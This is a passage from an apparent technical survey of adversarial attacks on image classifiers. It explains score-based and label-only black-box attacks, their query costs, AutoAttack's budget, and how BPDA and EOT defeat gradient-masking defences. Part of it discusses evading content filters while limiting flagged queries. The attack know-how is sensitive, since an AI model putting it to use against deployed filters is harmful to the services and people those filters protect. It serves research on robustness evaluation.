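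The toy classifier can illustrate the accept-if-better rule if the attack changes one value at a time instead of a square. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the attack starts with changes of (+0.1, +0.1, −0.1), which give a margin of 0.25. Switching the second change to −0.1 raises the margin to 0.45, so the attack rejects that switch. It then tries switching the first change to −0.1, which lowers the margin to −0.15, and the classifier misclassifies the input. FGSM reached the same point by using the gradient.

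The attack finds a rough pattern quickly with large squares, then refines it with smaller ones. In the ImageNet tests, the first squares cover 5% of the image, or 50 by 50 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. With a limit of 10,000 iterations, the area halves at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000, ending at 3 by 3 pixels. The starting area is the only setting a tester has to choose, and it doesn't need careful tuning. On ResNet-50, the attack averaged fewer than 140 queries at every starting area from 1.25% to 40%.

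The squares suit the way convolutional networks process images. The first layer of such a network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under each one. A change can affect one of these sums most when it covers every pixel under the filter. If the attacker may change 36 pixels and the filter is 3 by 3, a 6-by-6 square covers the whole filter in 16 positions, a 4-by-9 rectangle in 14, and a 3-by-12 strip in 10. Scattered pixels may not cover the whole filter in any position. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a given area, a shape as close as possible to a square covers the whole filter in the most positions.

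This argument is only heuristic, because it concerns the largest possible change in a filter's output. The actual change also depends on the signs of the weights. For instance, a filter whose weights add up to zero doesn't respond to a uniform shift of the pixels it covers.

Another reason to shift the whole square the same way is that the gradient often has the same sign across neighbouring pixels. If the gradient is constant over a 50-by-50 square, a uniform shift adds up 2,500 equal contributions. If each pixel's shift had a random sign instead, most contributions would cancel and the total would typically be about 50 times smaller.

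Andriushchenko and colleagues tested each choice separately on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. Every version of the attack eventually succeeded on all the images the network had classified correctly, so only the number of queries varied:

| Shape of each update | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
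| Scattered pixels | One per channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Changing squares instead of scattered pixels reduces the average number of queries from 401 to 153, and using one sign per channel reduces it to 73. Rectangles do nearly as well as squares, which suggests that keeping the changed pixels together matters much more than the exact shape. The striped start helps most on easy images, where it cuts the median by more than half.

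The same researchers compared Square Attack with other score-based attacks on three undefended ImageNet networks. One was Bandits, which estimates gradients using noise that is constant over tiles of the image. Another was SignHunter, which divides the image into blocks, tries switching each block between +ε and −ε, and then repeats this with smaller blocks. Each attack had up to 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the average number of queries, with the failure rate in brackets:

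| Network | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 957 (3.4%) | 471 (1.0%) | 197 (0.3%) |
| ResNet-50 | 727 (1.4%) | 129 (0.1%) | 73 (0.0%) |
| VGG-16 | 394 (2.0%) | 95 (0.3%) | 31 (0.0%) |

Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than SignHunter. Its median on VGG-16 was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images. Square Attack's designers ran this comparison, but they don't seem to have weakened the competing attacks. They fixed a bug in the Bandits code and measured a failure rate of 2.0% on VGG-16, where Bandits' own designers had reported 8.4%. The average query counts exclude failed attempts, which favours attacks that fail on hard images. Under an ℓ2 budget, this effect is large enough to change the ranking.

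Andriushchenko and colleagues also proved a convergence result for random search. If g is the loss and xₜ is the image after t iterations, then over a run of T iterations

min over t of E‖∇g(xₜ)‖₂ ≤ K / √T

where K depends on how smooth the loss is, on the size of the updates and on how far the loss falls. In other words, a long enough run comes close to a critical point, where the gradient is zero. That could be a local minimum, but it could also be a saddle point or a flat region, and nothing in the result says that the model misclassifies the image there.

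The proof also leaves out several features of the real attack. It assumes a smooth loss, which rules out networks that use the common ReLU units, and it has no perturbation budget. It also requires random updates to have some effect on the loss, on average, whichever way the gradient points. Uniform squares don't meet that condition, because a uniform 2-by-2 square has no first-order effect if the gradient alternates in sign like a checkerboard. Squares with independent signs do meet it, so the guarantee applies to an attack similar to the version that averaged 153 queries on ResNet-50, but not to the final attack, which averaged 73.

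Genetic search also uses scores without estimating a gradient. It keeps a population of altered images, discards those with poor scores, and produces new candidates by combining the better ones and adding random mutations. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, a 2019 attack of this kind called GenAttack could lower the accuracy of defences that randomise or discretise their inputs. Two related evolutionary attacks in their ImageNet comparison averaged 270 and 417 queries on ResNet-50.

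### Using only the label

When the model returns only a label, an attack that starts from the original image has nothing to compare, because every small change gets the same label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoided this problem by starting from an image that the model already gets wrong and moving it towards the original. Their Boundary Attack starts with random pixel values if it is untargeted, or with an image that the model assigns to the target class if it is targeted.

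The attack then walks along the decision boundary. It takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original unchanged, and queries the model. If the label is still wrong, it takes a small step towards the original and queries again. It keeps the new image only if the label is wrong there too, so the distance never increases.

The attack adjusts the length of both steps. Near a flat stretch of boundary, about half of random sideways steps should leave the input misclassified. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much over the length of a step, so the attack takes shorter ones. It also shortens the step towards the original when that step fails too often, and it has converged once the step's length is close to zero.

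On ResNet-50, this simple procedure was competitive with attacks that use gradients. The ℓ2 length of its typical change was about 15% greater than DeepFool's and about a third less than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack with default settings. However, it needed far more computation, averaging 1.2 million forward passes over 20 images, whereas DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes.

Ilyas and colleagues found a way to turn labels into scores by adding random noise to the current image many times and counting how often the model still gives the target label. The count works as a score because an image deep inside the target class keeps its label under noise more often than one near the edge. NES can then estimate a gradient from these counts. This takes many more queries, since each gradient estimate needs a batch of scores and each score needs a batch of queries. On Inception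 v3, the median number of queries rose from 11,550 with full scores to 2.7 million with labels only, and the success rate fell to 90%.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, cut the cost by estimating the gradient exactly where labels are most informative. Their attack, usually called HopSkipJump, begins each iteration with a binary search between the current wrong-label image and the original, which ends at a point x very close to the boundary. It then queries the model at many nearby points x + ru, where each u is a random direction of length 1, and computes

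ĝ = average of φ(x + ru) · u

where φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. At the boundary, about half the points fall on each side. Adding up the directions that lead to a wrong label, and subtracting those that don't, gives an arrow pointing straight across the boundary. Farther away, every point would have the same label and the average would be pure noise. Since the binary search always stops slightly on the wrong-label side, the attack also subtracts the mean of φ to reduce the noise from that imbalance.

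Next, HopSkipJump moves the image along ĝ, deeper into the wrong-label region. It first tries a step equal to the image's distance from the original divided by √t, where t is the iteration number. It then halves the step until the label is wrong. Another binary search brings the image back to the boundary, usually at a point closer to the original. The number of directions starts at 100 and grows in proportion to √t.

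The random directions have to cover the sphere evenly, because labels give the sign of each slope but not its size. In the toy example, all four directions in the SPSA table raise the margin, so an estimate built from their labels would be (−1, 0, 0), which misses the second and third values. Chen and colleagues showed that with evenly spread directions, the average estimate approaches the true direction as r shrinks. Their bound on the remaining error grows with (rd)², where d is the number of pixel values, so they set r to the current distance divided by d. For a CIFAR-10 image at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, r is about 0.00016.

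They also proved that the attack reaches a stationary point, where the boundary is perpendicular to the line back to the original. The proof covers models with two classes and assumes the attacker has the true gradient, so it doesn't guarantee the same result when the attack estimates the gradient.

The practical gain over the Boundary Attack is clear in their tests on ResNets, which give the median ℓ2 distance after a fixed number of queries:

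| Test | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
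| ImageNet, targeted | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

In all three tests, HopSkipJump got closer to the original image with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. When the Boundary Attack rejects a step, it has used a query without changing the image. HopSkipJump uses both correct and incorrect labels to estimate which direction to move.

### When the gradient is masked

Gradient masking can still affect an attack that doesn't use the backward pass. An estimator with a tiny step measures almost the same slope that the backward pass would compute, including any faults. For example, if the network's probability for the correct class rounds to 1, both of the estimator's queries return the same value, so the estimated slope is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Using the logits would fix this, but many services don't return them.

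A larger step can help if the loss is rough only on a small scale. For example, the one-input loss L(t) = t + 0.05 sin(200t) rises overall, but its ripples are so steep that its derivative is negative at almost half of all points. An attacker who follows the derivative, or measures the slope with a very small step r, will often go the wrong way. With r = 0.05, the measured slope lies between about 0.46 and 1.54, so it has the right sign everywhere.

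Larger steps also help when a model's scores vary randomly. If each score has random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the estimated slope has an error of about 7 with r = 0.001 and about 0.14 with r = 0.05. The attacker can also reduce the error by averaging more measurements, but that takes more queries.

These remedies have limits. Brendel and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that some robust training methods create a sharp-edged plateau around each image. Numerical estimates can't reveal the slope either if their steps stay on the plateau. *NATTACK* (2019) found that the performance of NES varied from one network to another, and suggested that its estimates become unstable when a network isn't smooth.

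Uesato and colleagues used SPSA's finite steps to check whether adversarial training had caused PGD to miss weaknesses in a CIFAR-10 network. At a budget of 8/255, the network's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. So finite steps don't always make an attack stronger, and on this network they gave little sign that the gradients were misleading.

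Square Attack depends even less on the local slope. It compares two scores without dividing by a small distance, and its ±2ε updates are as large as the budget allows, so small ripples and flat spots matter less. This is probably why it works on several masked networks that a short run of PGD fails to break. It still fails if every proposal returns exactly the same score, because it accepts only proposals that improve the score. The convergence result doesn't help in that case, since the gradient on a perfectly flat region is already zero.

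Attacks that use only labels avoid the problem of flat scores because rescaling the logits doesn't move the decision boundary. Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on an MNIST network with defensive distillation, a training method that masks gradients by making the logits much larger. At an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3, the attack succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the attack succeeded on 11.0% with 50,000 queries, compared with 7.4% for an early version of PGD.

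The attack has more trouble when a classifier's outputs near the boundary change from query to query. Chen and colleagues encountered this with a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The binary search became unstable, and they had to make it stop earlier. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the attack to classifiers with random outputs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's owner could also restrict queries near the boundary, or add an "unknown" label for inputs on which the model has low confidence.

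## How much does each kind of attack cost, and how often does it succeed?

Search-based attacks usually need many more passes through the network than gradient-based ones, because a query provides much less information than a backward pass. For a researcher who has the weights, the extra passes take more computing time, while an outsider may have to pay a fee for each query or risk losing an account.

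### What an attacker spends

One step of PGD takes about as much arithmetic as two or three forward passes, because it consists of a forward pass and a backward pass. In training, a backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, because it computes derivatives for the weights as well as for each layer's inputs. An attack needs only the derivatives that lead back to the image, so its backward pass can take about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, or about twice as much if the software computes the weight derivatives anyway.

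A backward pass also takes more memory than a plain query, because the computer has to keep every layer's intermediate values until it has worked back through them. In a plain query, it can discard each layer's values once later layers have used them. A search uses only plain queries, so a tester running one can fit more images on a graphics card at once.

The number of passes is only a rough guide to how long an attack takes. The thousands of queries in one SPSA iteration don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel. But PGD's steps and Square Attack's proposals have to run in order, because each one starts from the result of the last. Testers compensate by attacking many images at once.

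Attacks take longer when the network is slow to run. PixelDefend, a defence from 2017, runs an optimisation to clean each image before classifying it, so every query an attacker makes includes that optimisation. This made SPSA so slow that Uesato and colleagues ran it against PixelDefend on only 100 images, instead of the 1,000 they used for other defences. They warned that a run with more computation might find further adversarial examples.

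An outside attacker may have to pay for each query. The NES attack on Inception v3 needed a median of 11,550 queries when the model returned scores and 2.7 million when it returned only labels. If a service charged a tenth of a cent per query and answered ten queries a second, the first attack would cost about $12 and take about 20 minutes, while the second would cost $2,700 and take about three days.

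Some queries also cost more than others. A content filter, for example, may suspend an account that keeps submitting images it recognises as forbidden. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore count these flagged queries separately:

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Here c₀ is the base cost of every query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a query that the system flags. The researchers ran five decision-based attacks on an ImageNet classifier and treated each image's original class as the forbidden one. At least half of each attack's queries would have been flagged. HopSkipJump has this problem by design, because it samples points around the decision boundary and about half of them fall in the forbidden class. The Boundary Attack needed 2.6 times as many total queries as HopSkipJump to reach the same median ℓ2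 distance, and four times as many flagged queries.

Debenedetti and colleagues also designed attacks that make fewer flagged queries but more harmless ones. Their stealthiest ℓ2 attack cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but made at least 350 times as many harmless queries, so it is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs about 1,000 times as much as a harmless one. The real costs are hard to estimate and differ between services, so the researchers recommend reporting both counts and letting readers apply their own prices.

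### Why estimated gradients take so many queries

SPSA's cost grows with the size of the image, and a short calculation shows how fast. Suppose that the loss is linear over the small distance the attack tests and that the scores contain no noise. Each pair of queries then measures the slope v·g exactly, where g is the true gradient, with d entries, and v is a random direction made of +1s and −1s. With n independent directions, the estimate is

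ĝ = (1/n) · Σ (vᵢ·g) vᵢ

The cosine of the angle between ĝ and g shows how good the estimate is. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Scale g to length 1, and the calculation has three steps:

1. The part of ĝ that lies along g is the average of the squared slopes (vᵢ·g)². Its expected value is 1, because the signs in each direction are independent and the cross terms average out to zero.
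2. The squared length of ĝ is a sum over all pairs of directions, divided by n². Each of the n directions paired with itself contributes d on average, since its own squared length is d. Each of the n(n − 1) pairs of different directions contributes 1 on average. The total is (nd + n(n − 1))/n², or (n + d − 1)/n.
3. Dividing the part along g by the whole length gives

cosine ≈ √(n / (n + d − 1))

The last step replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages, which is accurate when n is large. The table applies the formula to a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, and to an ImageNet photograph 224 pixels wide, with 150,528:

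| Directions | Queries | Cosine, CIFAR-10 | Cosine, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 512 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 2,048 | 4,096 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| 8,192 | 16,384 | 0.85 | 0.23 |

Estimating the gradient for an ImageNet photograph to a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true gradient would take about 640,000 directions, or 1.3 million queries at two per direction. A single backward pass gives the exact gradient.

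NES uses Gaussian directions, which change the −1 in the formula to +1. The change makes no visible difference at these sizes, which fits the nearly identical results of SPSA and NES in Uesato and colleagues' tests.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the cosine equals the fraction of the maximum possible progress that a step makes, as long as the loss stays linear. An ℓ∞ attack that uses only the signs of the estimate does slightly worse. If all the true derivatives have the same size, 256 directions give the right sign for about 61% of the values in the CIFAR-10 image but only 51.6% of those in the ImageNet photograph. Wrong moves cancel some of the right ones, so the loss changes by about 23% of the maximum for the CIFAR-10 image and 3% for the ImageNet photograph.

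An attack can still succeed with estimates this poor because it makes many of them. Their errors are independent and tend to cancel, while the true gradient may change little from one step to the next. If the gradient didn't change, averaging 300 estimates of 256 directions each would raise the cosine for the ImageNet photograph from 0.04 to 0.58. In Uesato and colleagues' comparison, SPSA with those settings reduced accuracy from 75% to 29%.

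The formula also assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Neighbouring pixels often have gradients of the same sign, and an attacker can use this by choosing directions that are constant over tiles of 8 by 8 pixels. This leaves only 2,352 independent values, and 256 directions give a cosine of 0.31 with the part of the gradient that tiles can represent. If the cosine between that part and the full gradient is a, the estimate's cosine with the full gradient is 0.31a. Tiling therefore helps whenever a is above about 0.13.

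Square Attack changes the image in uniform squares, which exploits the same regularity and helps it fool an ordinary ImageNet network in fewer queries than SPSA uses for one poor gradient estimate.

### Undefended networks

Most attacks eventually succeed on undefended networks, so they differ mainly in how many queries they need. On Uesato and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, SPSA, NES and ZOO each reduced accuracy from 94.5% to 0% with fewer than 32,768 queries per image. SPSA reduced it to below 5% with 2,048.

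Attacks on ImageNet took far more queries. The SPSA run that brought ResNet-50 down to 2% accuracy had a limit of about 1.2 million queries per image, though most of the attacks succeeded well before reaching it. Runs with more slope measurements per iteration took longer to produce their first successes but were more reliable in the end.

Square Attack's average of 73 queries on ResNet-50 is thousands of times lower than the count Uesato and colleagues reported, but the attack was allowed to change the image more. Andriushchenko and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 0.05, or about 12.75 out of 255, while Uesato and colleagues allowed 2 out of 255, less than a sixth as much. A query count is hard to interpret without the perturbation budget, and it also depends on whether the attack has to produce a particular wrong label.

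*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compared image classifiers on several measures of quality, found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all networks without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. Scores this low were almost useless for ranking the networks, so the paper used FGSM and PGD for its main comparison.

### What AutoAttack costs

AutoAttack has fixed settings, so the most computation it can use per image is easy to work out. Croce and Hein gave each run of a gradient-based attack 100 iterations. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy runs once. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss and the targeted version of FAB each run nine times, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. Square Attack runs once, with up to 5,000 queries.

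The table converts these passes into a single unit under two assumptions about how much compute a backward pass takes. It counts each FAB iteration as one forward and one backward pass, and leaves out the 27 forward passes added by FAB's short final searches.

| Component | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost if a backward pass equals one forward pass | Cost if it equals two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
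| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| FAB, targeted | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 6,900 | 1,900 | 8,800 | 10,700 |

Square Attack is the most expensive component either way, taking 57% of the total under the first assumption and 47% under the second.

A tester who wants only the combined result can drop an image as soon as one attack breaks it, which reduces the average computation per image. One of Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks classifies 87.14% of unaltered images correctly, and the first Auto-PGD run reduces that to 44.75%. Only the images still classified correctly need the other three attacks. If a backward pass takes as much computation as a forward pass, the average over all test images is at most about 4,000 forward passes. Testing a robust network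 takes more computation than testing a weak one because more of its images go through the whole sequence.

Square Attack uses over half of those 4,000 passes but achieves very little on this network. Targeted Auto-PGD alone leaves 44.28% accuracy and the full set leaves 44.04%, so the other three attacks together lower accuracy by only another 0.24 points. Running Square Attack makes more sense as a precaution for networks on which the gradient-based attacks fail.

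Croce and Hein chose the targeted version of FAB partly to save computation. The untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at each step, which takes too much time and memory with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The targeted version compares the correct class with one other. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

The targeted DLR attack reduced accuracy more than its untargeted version on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network that Engstrom and colleagues released in 2019, accuracy was 27.7% under the targeted attack and 32.0% under the untargeted one. However, the targeted attack had 900 iterations and the untargeted one had 500, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

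Attacks need considerably more computation when a network's outputs are random. For these networks, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every Auto-PGD step and 20 queries for every Square Attack proposal. They limited Square Attack to 1,000 proposals to save time, which still meant 20,000 queries per image. A randomised CIFAR-10 ensemble by Wang and colleagues was 82.39% accurate without an attack, 78.61% accurate under Square Attack and 48.81% accurate under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. This Auto-PGD attack used 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes.

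### Success on adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training greatly reduces the success of search-based attacks. In *RobustBlack* (2024), a test of black-box attacks against modern defences, Square Attack was the strongest, but its success rate fell from 79.04% on an undefended network to 16.06% on one with simple adversarial training. The test allowed only small perturbations, which probably explains why about a fifth of the attacks failed even on the undefended network.

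Gradient-based attacks suffer too, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet they keep a clear lead. On Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, targeted Auto-PGD broke 49% of the images that the network had classified correctly, and Square Attack broke 39%. On Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet network, the success rates were 56% and 26%. The table gives the accuracy that each attack left in Croce and Hein's tests. The last column divides the number of images that Square Attack broke by the number that targeted Auto-PGD broke:

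| Adversarially trained network | Budget | Unaltered images | Targeted Auto-PGD | Square Attack | Ratio of broken images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry, MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 98.53% | 90.57% | 88.56% | 1.25 |
| Madry, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 0.79 |
| Engstrom, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 90.83% | 69.24% | 80.92% | 0.46 |
| Engstrom, ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 63.4% | 27.7% | 46.8% | 0.46 |
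| Engstrom, ImageNet | ℓ2, 3 | 55.3% | 28.3% | 46.6% | 0.32 |

In all five tests, Square Attack could make up to 5,000 forward passes, while targeted Auto-PGD used the equivalent of 1,800 to 2,700. An attacker who has the weights of a CIFAR-10 or ImageNet network like these would therefore do better with a gradient-based attack than with Square Attack, even with less computation.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, Square Attack does worse relative to Auto-PGD as the images get larger. This may be because a fixed number of queries has to cover more pixel values, but the networks and budgets also differ, so these five results can't isolate the cause. Image size isn't the only factor, because Square Attack also does much worse under the ℓ2 budget than under the ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 images of the same size. One likely reason is that an ℓ2 attack that has used its whole budget can strengthen the change in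 one part of the image only by weakening it in another.

The ranking reverses on MNIST, where Square Attack was the strongest of the four components on eight of the nine networks Croce and Hein tested. Its lead over the best gradient-based attack on those eight ranged from 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points. The largest gap was on a network by Jang and colleagues, where accuracy was 88.00% under Square Attack and 93.56% under the best gradient-based attack. On the ninth network, Square Attack and targeted Auto-PGD both reduced accuracy to 0.00%.

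Andriushchenko and colleagues also gave Square Attack far more queries on two of these networks, running it 50 times per image with up to 20,000 queries each time, for a maximum of a million. On Madry and colleagues' MNIST network, this left 88.25% accuracy, only 0.31 points lower than the 5,000-query run in AutoAttack. The best white-box result at the time was 88.13%. On the other network, trained with a method called TRADES, the longer attack left 92.58% accuracy, compared with 93.33% for the best white-box result. The single 5,000-query run left 92.97%, which was about half of that improvement.

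Gradient-based attacks also succeed more often than search-based ones on some data other than images. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) compared six attacks of each kind on classifiers that detect malicious network traffic. On a small neural network, FGSM, a gradient-based attack, succeeded 99.48% of the time. The search-based attacks varied widely on the same network, where the best succeeded 85.97% of the time and ZOO only 2.32%. The comparison fixed the size of the change for each type of attack, but that doesn't equalise computation.

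The study also covered decision trees and two kinds of tree ensemble. These models sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests, so they have no useful gradient, and none of the six gradient-based attacks could run on them. HopSkipJump, which doesn't need the model's gradient, succeeded between 97.67% and 99.74% of the time.

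## How can gradient masking make a model look more robust than it is?

A neural network, like a decision tree, can be easy to fool even when its gradients are of little use to an attacker. Gradient masking hides adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks without removing them, so a tester who relies on these attacks will report a robust accuracy that is too high.

A staircase function is enough to cause this. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, used one that rounds each value up to the next of c evenly spaced levels:

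h(x) = ceil(cx) / c

Each step is flat, so the derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. Suppose a classifier takes a single number x between 0 and 1 and has a margin of 0.61 − x. The attacker starts at x = 0.57 and may change x by up to 0.05. The table compares this classifier with one that first passes x through a ten-level staircase, which makes its margin 0.61 − h(x):

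| Classifier | Margin at 0.57 | Derivative at 0.57 | Margin at 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the staircase | 0.04 | −1 | −0.01 |
| With the staircase | 0.01 | 0 | −0.09 |

Both classifiers are right at x = 0.57 and wrong at x = 0.62. Without the staircase, an attacker who follows the derivative increases x and soon reaches 0.62. The staircase makes the derivative zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point, even though the range of adversarial examples is now wider, beginning just above 0.60 instead of 0.61.

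A score-based attack can still work here if its steps are large enough. Comparing the margins at 0.52 and 0.62 gives a slope of −1, which is the right direction, but the closer points 0.56 and 0.58 give a slope of zero.

Goodfellow's staircase has 255 levels. An 8-bit image file already stores every pixel value as a multiple of 1/255, so the staircase leaves such images unchanged. It therefore removes no adversarial example that can be saved as an 8-bit image, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Replacing the jumps with very steep ramps would make the function continuous but wouldn't help the attacker much, because the gradient would still be zero at nearly every point.

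Some published defences contain a staircase of this kind. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) gives the example of bit-depth reduction, which rounds pixel values to fewer levels before the network classifies the image. Masking can also produce gradients that point the wrong way or are mostly noise, which are no more useful than a gradient of zero.

### Three kinds of masking and their remedies

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three ways a defence can spoil its gradients and a way around each. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by a defence's design rather than by training.

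Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, either because part of the defence isn't differentiable or because of numerical errors, such as the rounding that makes cross-entropy attacks fail on very confident networks. Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass they replace the part that causes the problem with a similar function that has a useful derivative.

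Many defences clean up an image with a preprocessor g and then classify it with an ordinary network f. If g changes the image only slightly, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which has a derivative of 1. The attacker then uses

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

In the staircase example, the attack computes h(0.57) = 0.6 and then treats h as if it had a slope of 1. The margin's derivative becomes −1, so the attack moves x up to 0.62, where the real classifier fails.

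The identity doesn't suit thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six thresholds. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp that starts at the same threshold. The designers' own attack had reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 50% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Their attack, BPDA, reduced it to 1% at half that budget and 0% at the full budget.

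The designers had also combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the 47% of an adversarially trained network without the encoding. The designers had trained the defended network on examples from their own weaker attack, so it never learned to resist stronger ones.

BPDA needs the real defence on the forward pass, because an attack that uses the stand-in on both passes targets a different model. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack became many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend.

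Stochastic gradients occur when a defence makes random choices each time it runs. A gradient from one run describes only that run, so an attacker who follows it may find a change that fails on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) instead uses the average gradient over many random runs. If t is a random transformation of the input, then

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

and the attacker estimates the right-hand side by sampling a few transformations at each step.

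For example, suppose a defence applies one of two transformations, A or B, to an input with two values. The margin is 0.08 under both. Its gradient is (1, 2) under A and (−2, 2.5) under B, and the attacker may change each value by 0.1:

| Gradient used | Change to the input | Margin under A | Margin under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.22 | 0.03 |
| Average of A and B | (+0.1, −0.1) | −0.02 | −0.37 |

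Following A's gradient produces an input that fools the classifier only half the time. Following the average gradient produces one that fools it every time, though by a smaller margin under A.

One of the randomised defences that Athalye and colleagues tested resizes each ImageNet picture to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then pads it to 331 with the picture at a random position. This allows 12,528 patterns. The defence's designers had attacked a small fixed set of them, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT) samples new patterns at each step, so it doesn't have to cover them all. It reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

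Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off units in the network. Its designers tested it with a single gradient step. A longer attack that averaged ten gradients at each step and fixed a numerical problem in the backward pass reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with perturbations of up to 0.031.

Vanishing and exploding gradients tend to occur when a defence runs a long loop of computations before classifying the image, because the backward pass multiplies the derivatives of all the steps together. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 makes it almost 14,000 times larger.

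Athalye and colleagues avoid differentiating through the loop by reparameterising the input. If g is the loop, the attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker can then search over z and differentiate f(h(z)), which does not contain the loop.

Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with the closest image that a generative network can produce. They first searched among the generator's own outputs and found digits that looked right to a person but fooled the classifier. A perfect version of the defence would have passed these images on unchanged, but the actual defence finds the closest image only approximately, and that error was enough to make the attack fail. They then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images.

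### How common it was in 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, whose defences claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of them completely and Defense-GAN partially:

| Defence | Images | Kind of masking | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | BPDA | 0% |
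| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered, partly stochastic | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | High-confidence examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing | BPDA | 55% |

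The figures are for each defence alone, without adversarial training. Local intrinsic dimensionality doesn't quite belong on the list, because its designers proposed it for detecting adversarial examples and told Athalye and colleagues that they hadn't intended it as a defence.

The nine papers came from one year of one conference, so finding masking in seven of them is weak evidence of how common it is among all defences. The other two papers used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't lower the accuracy that either had reported. The absence of masking makes a robustness figure more believable, but the figure can still be low. One of these two networks had about 15% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where ordinary adversarial training kept more than 70%.

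### Search broke some defences and better gradients broke others

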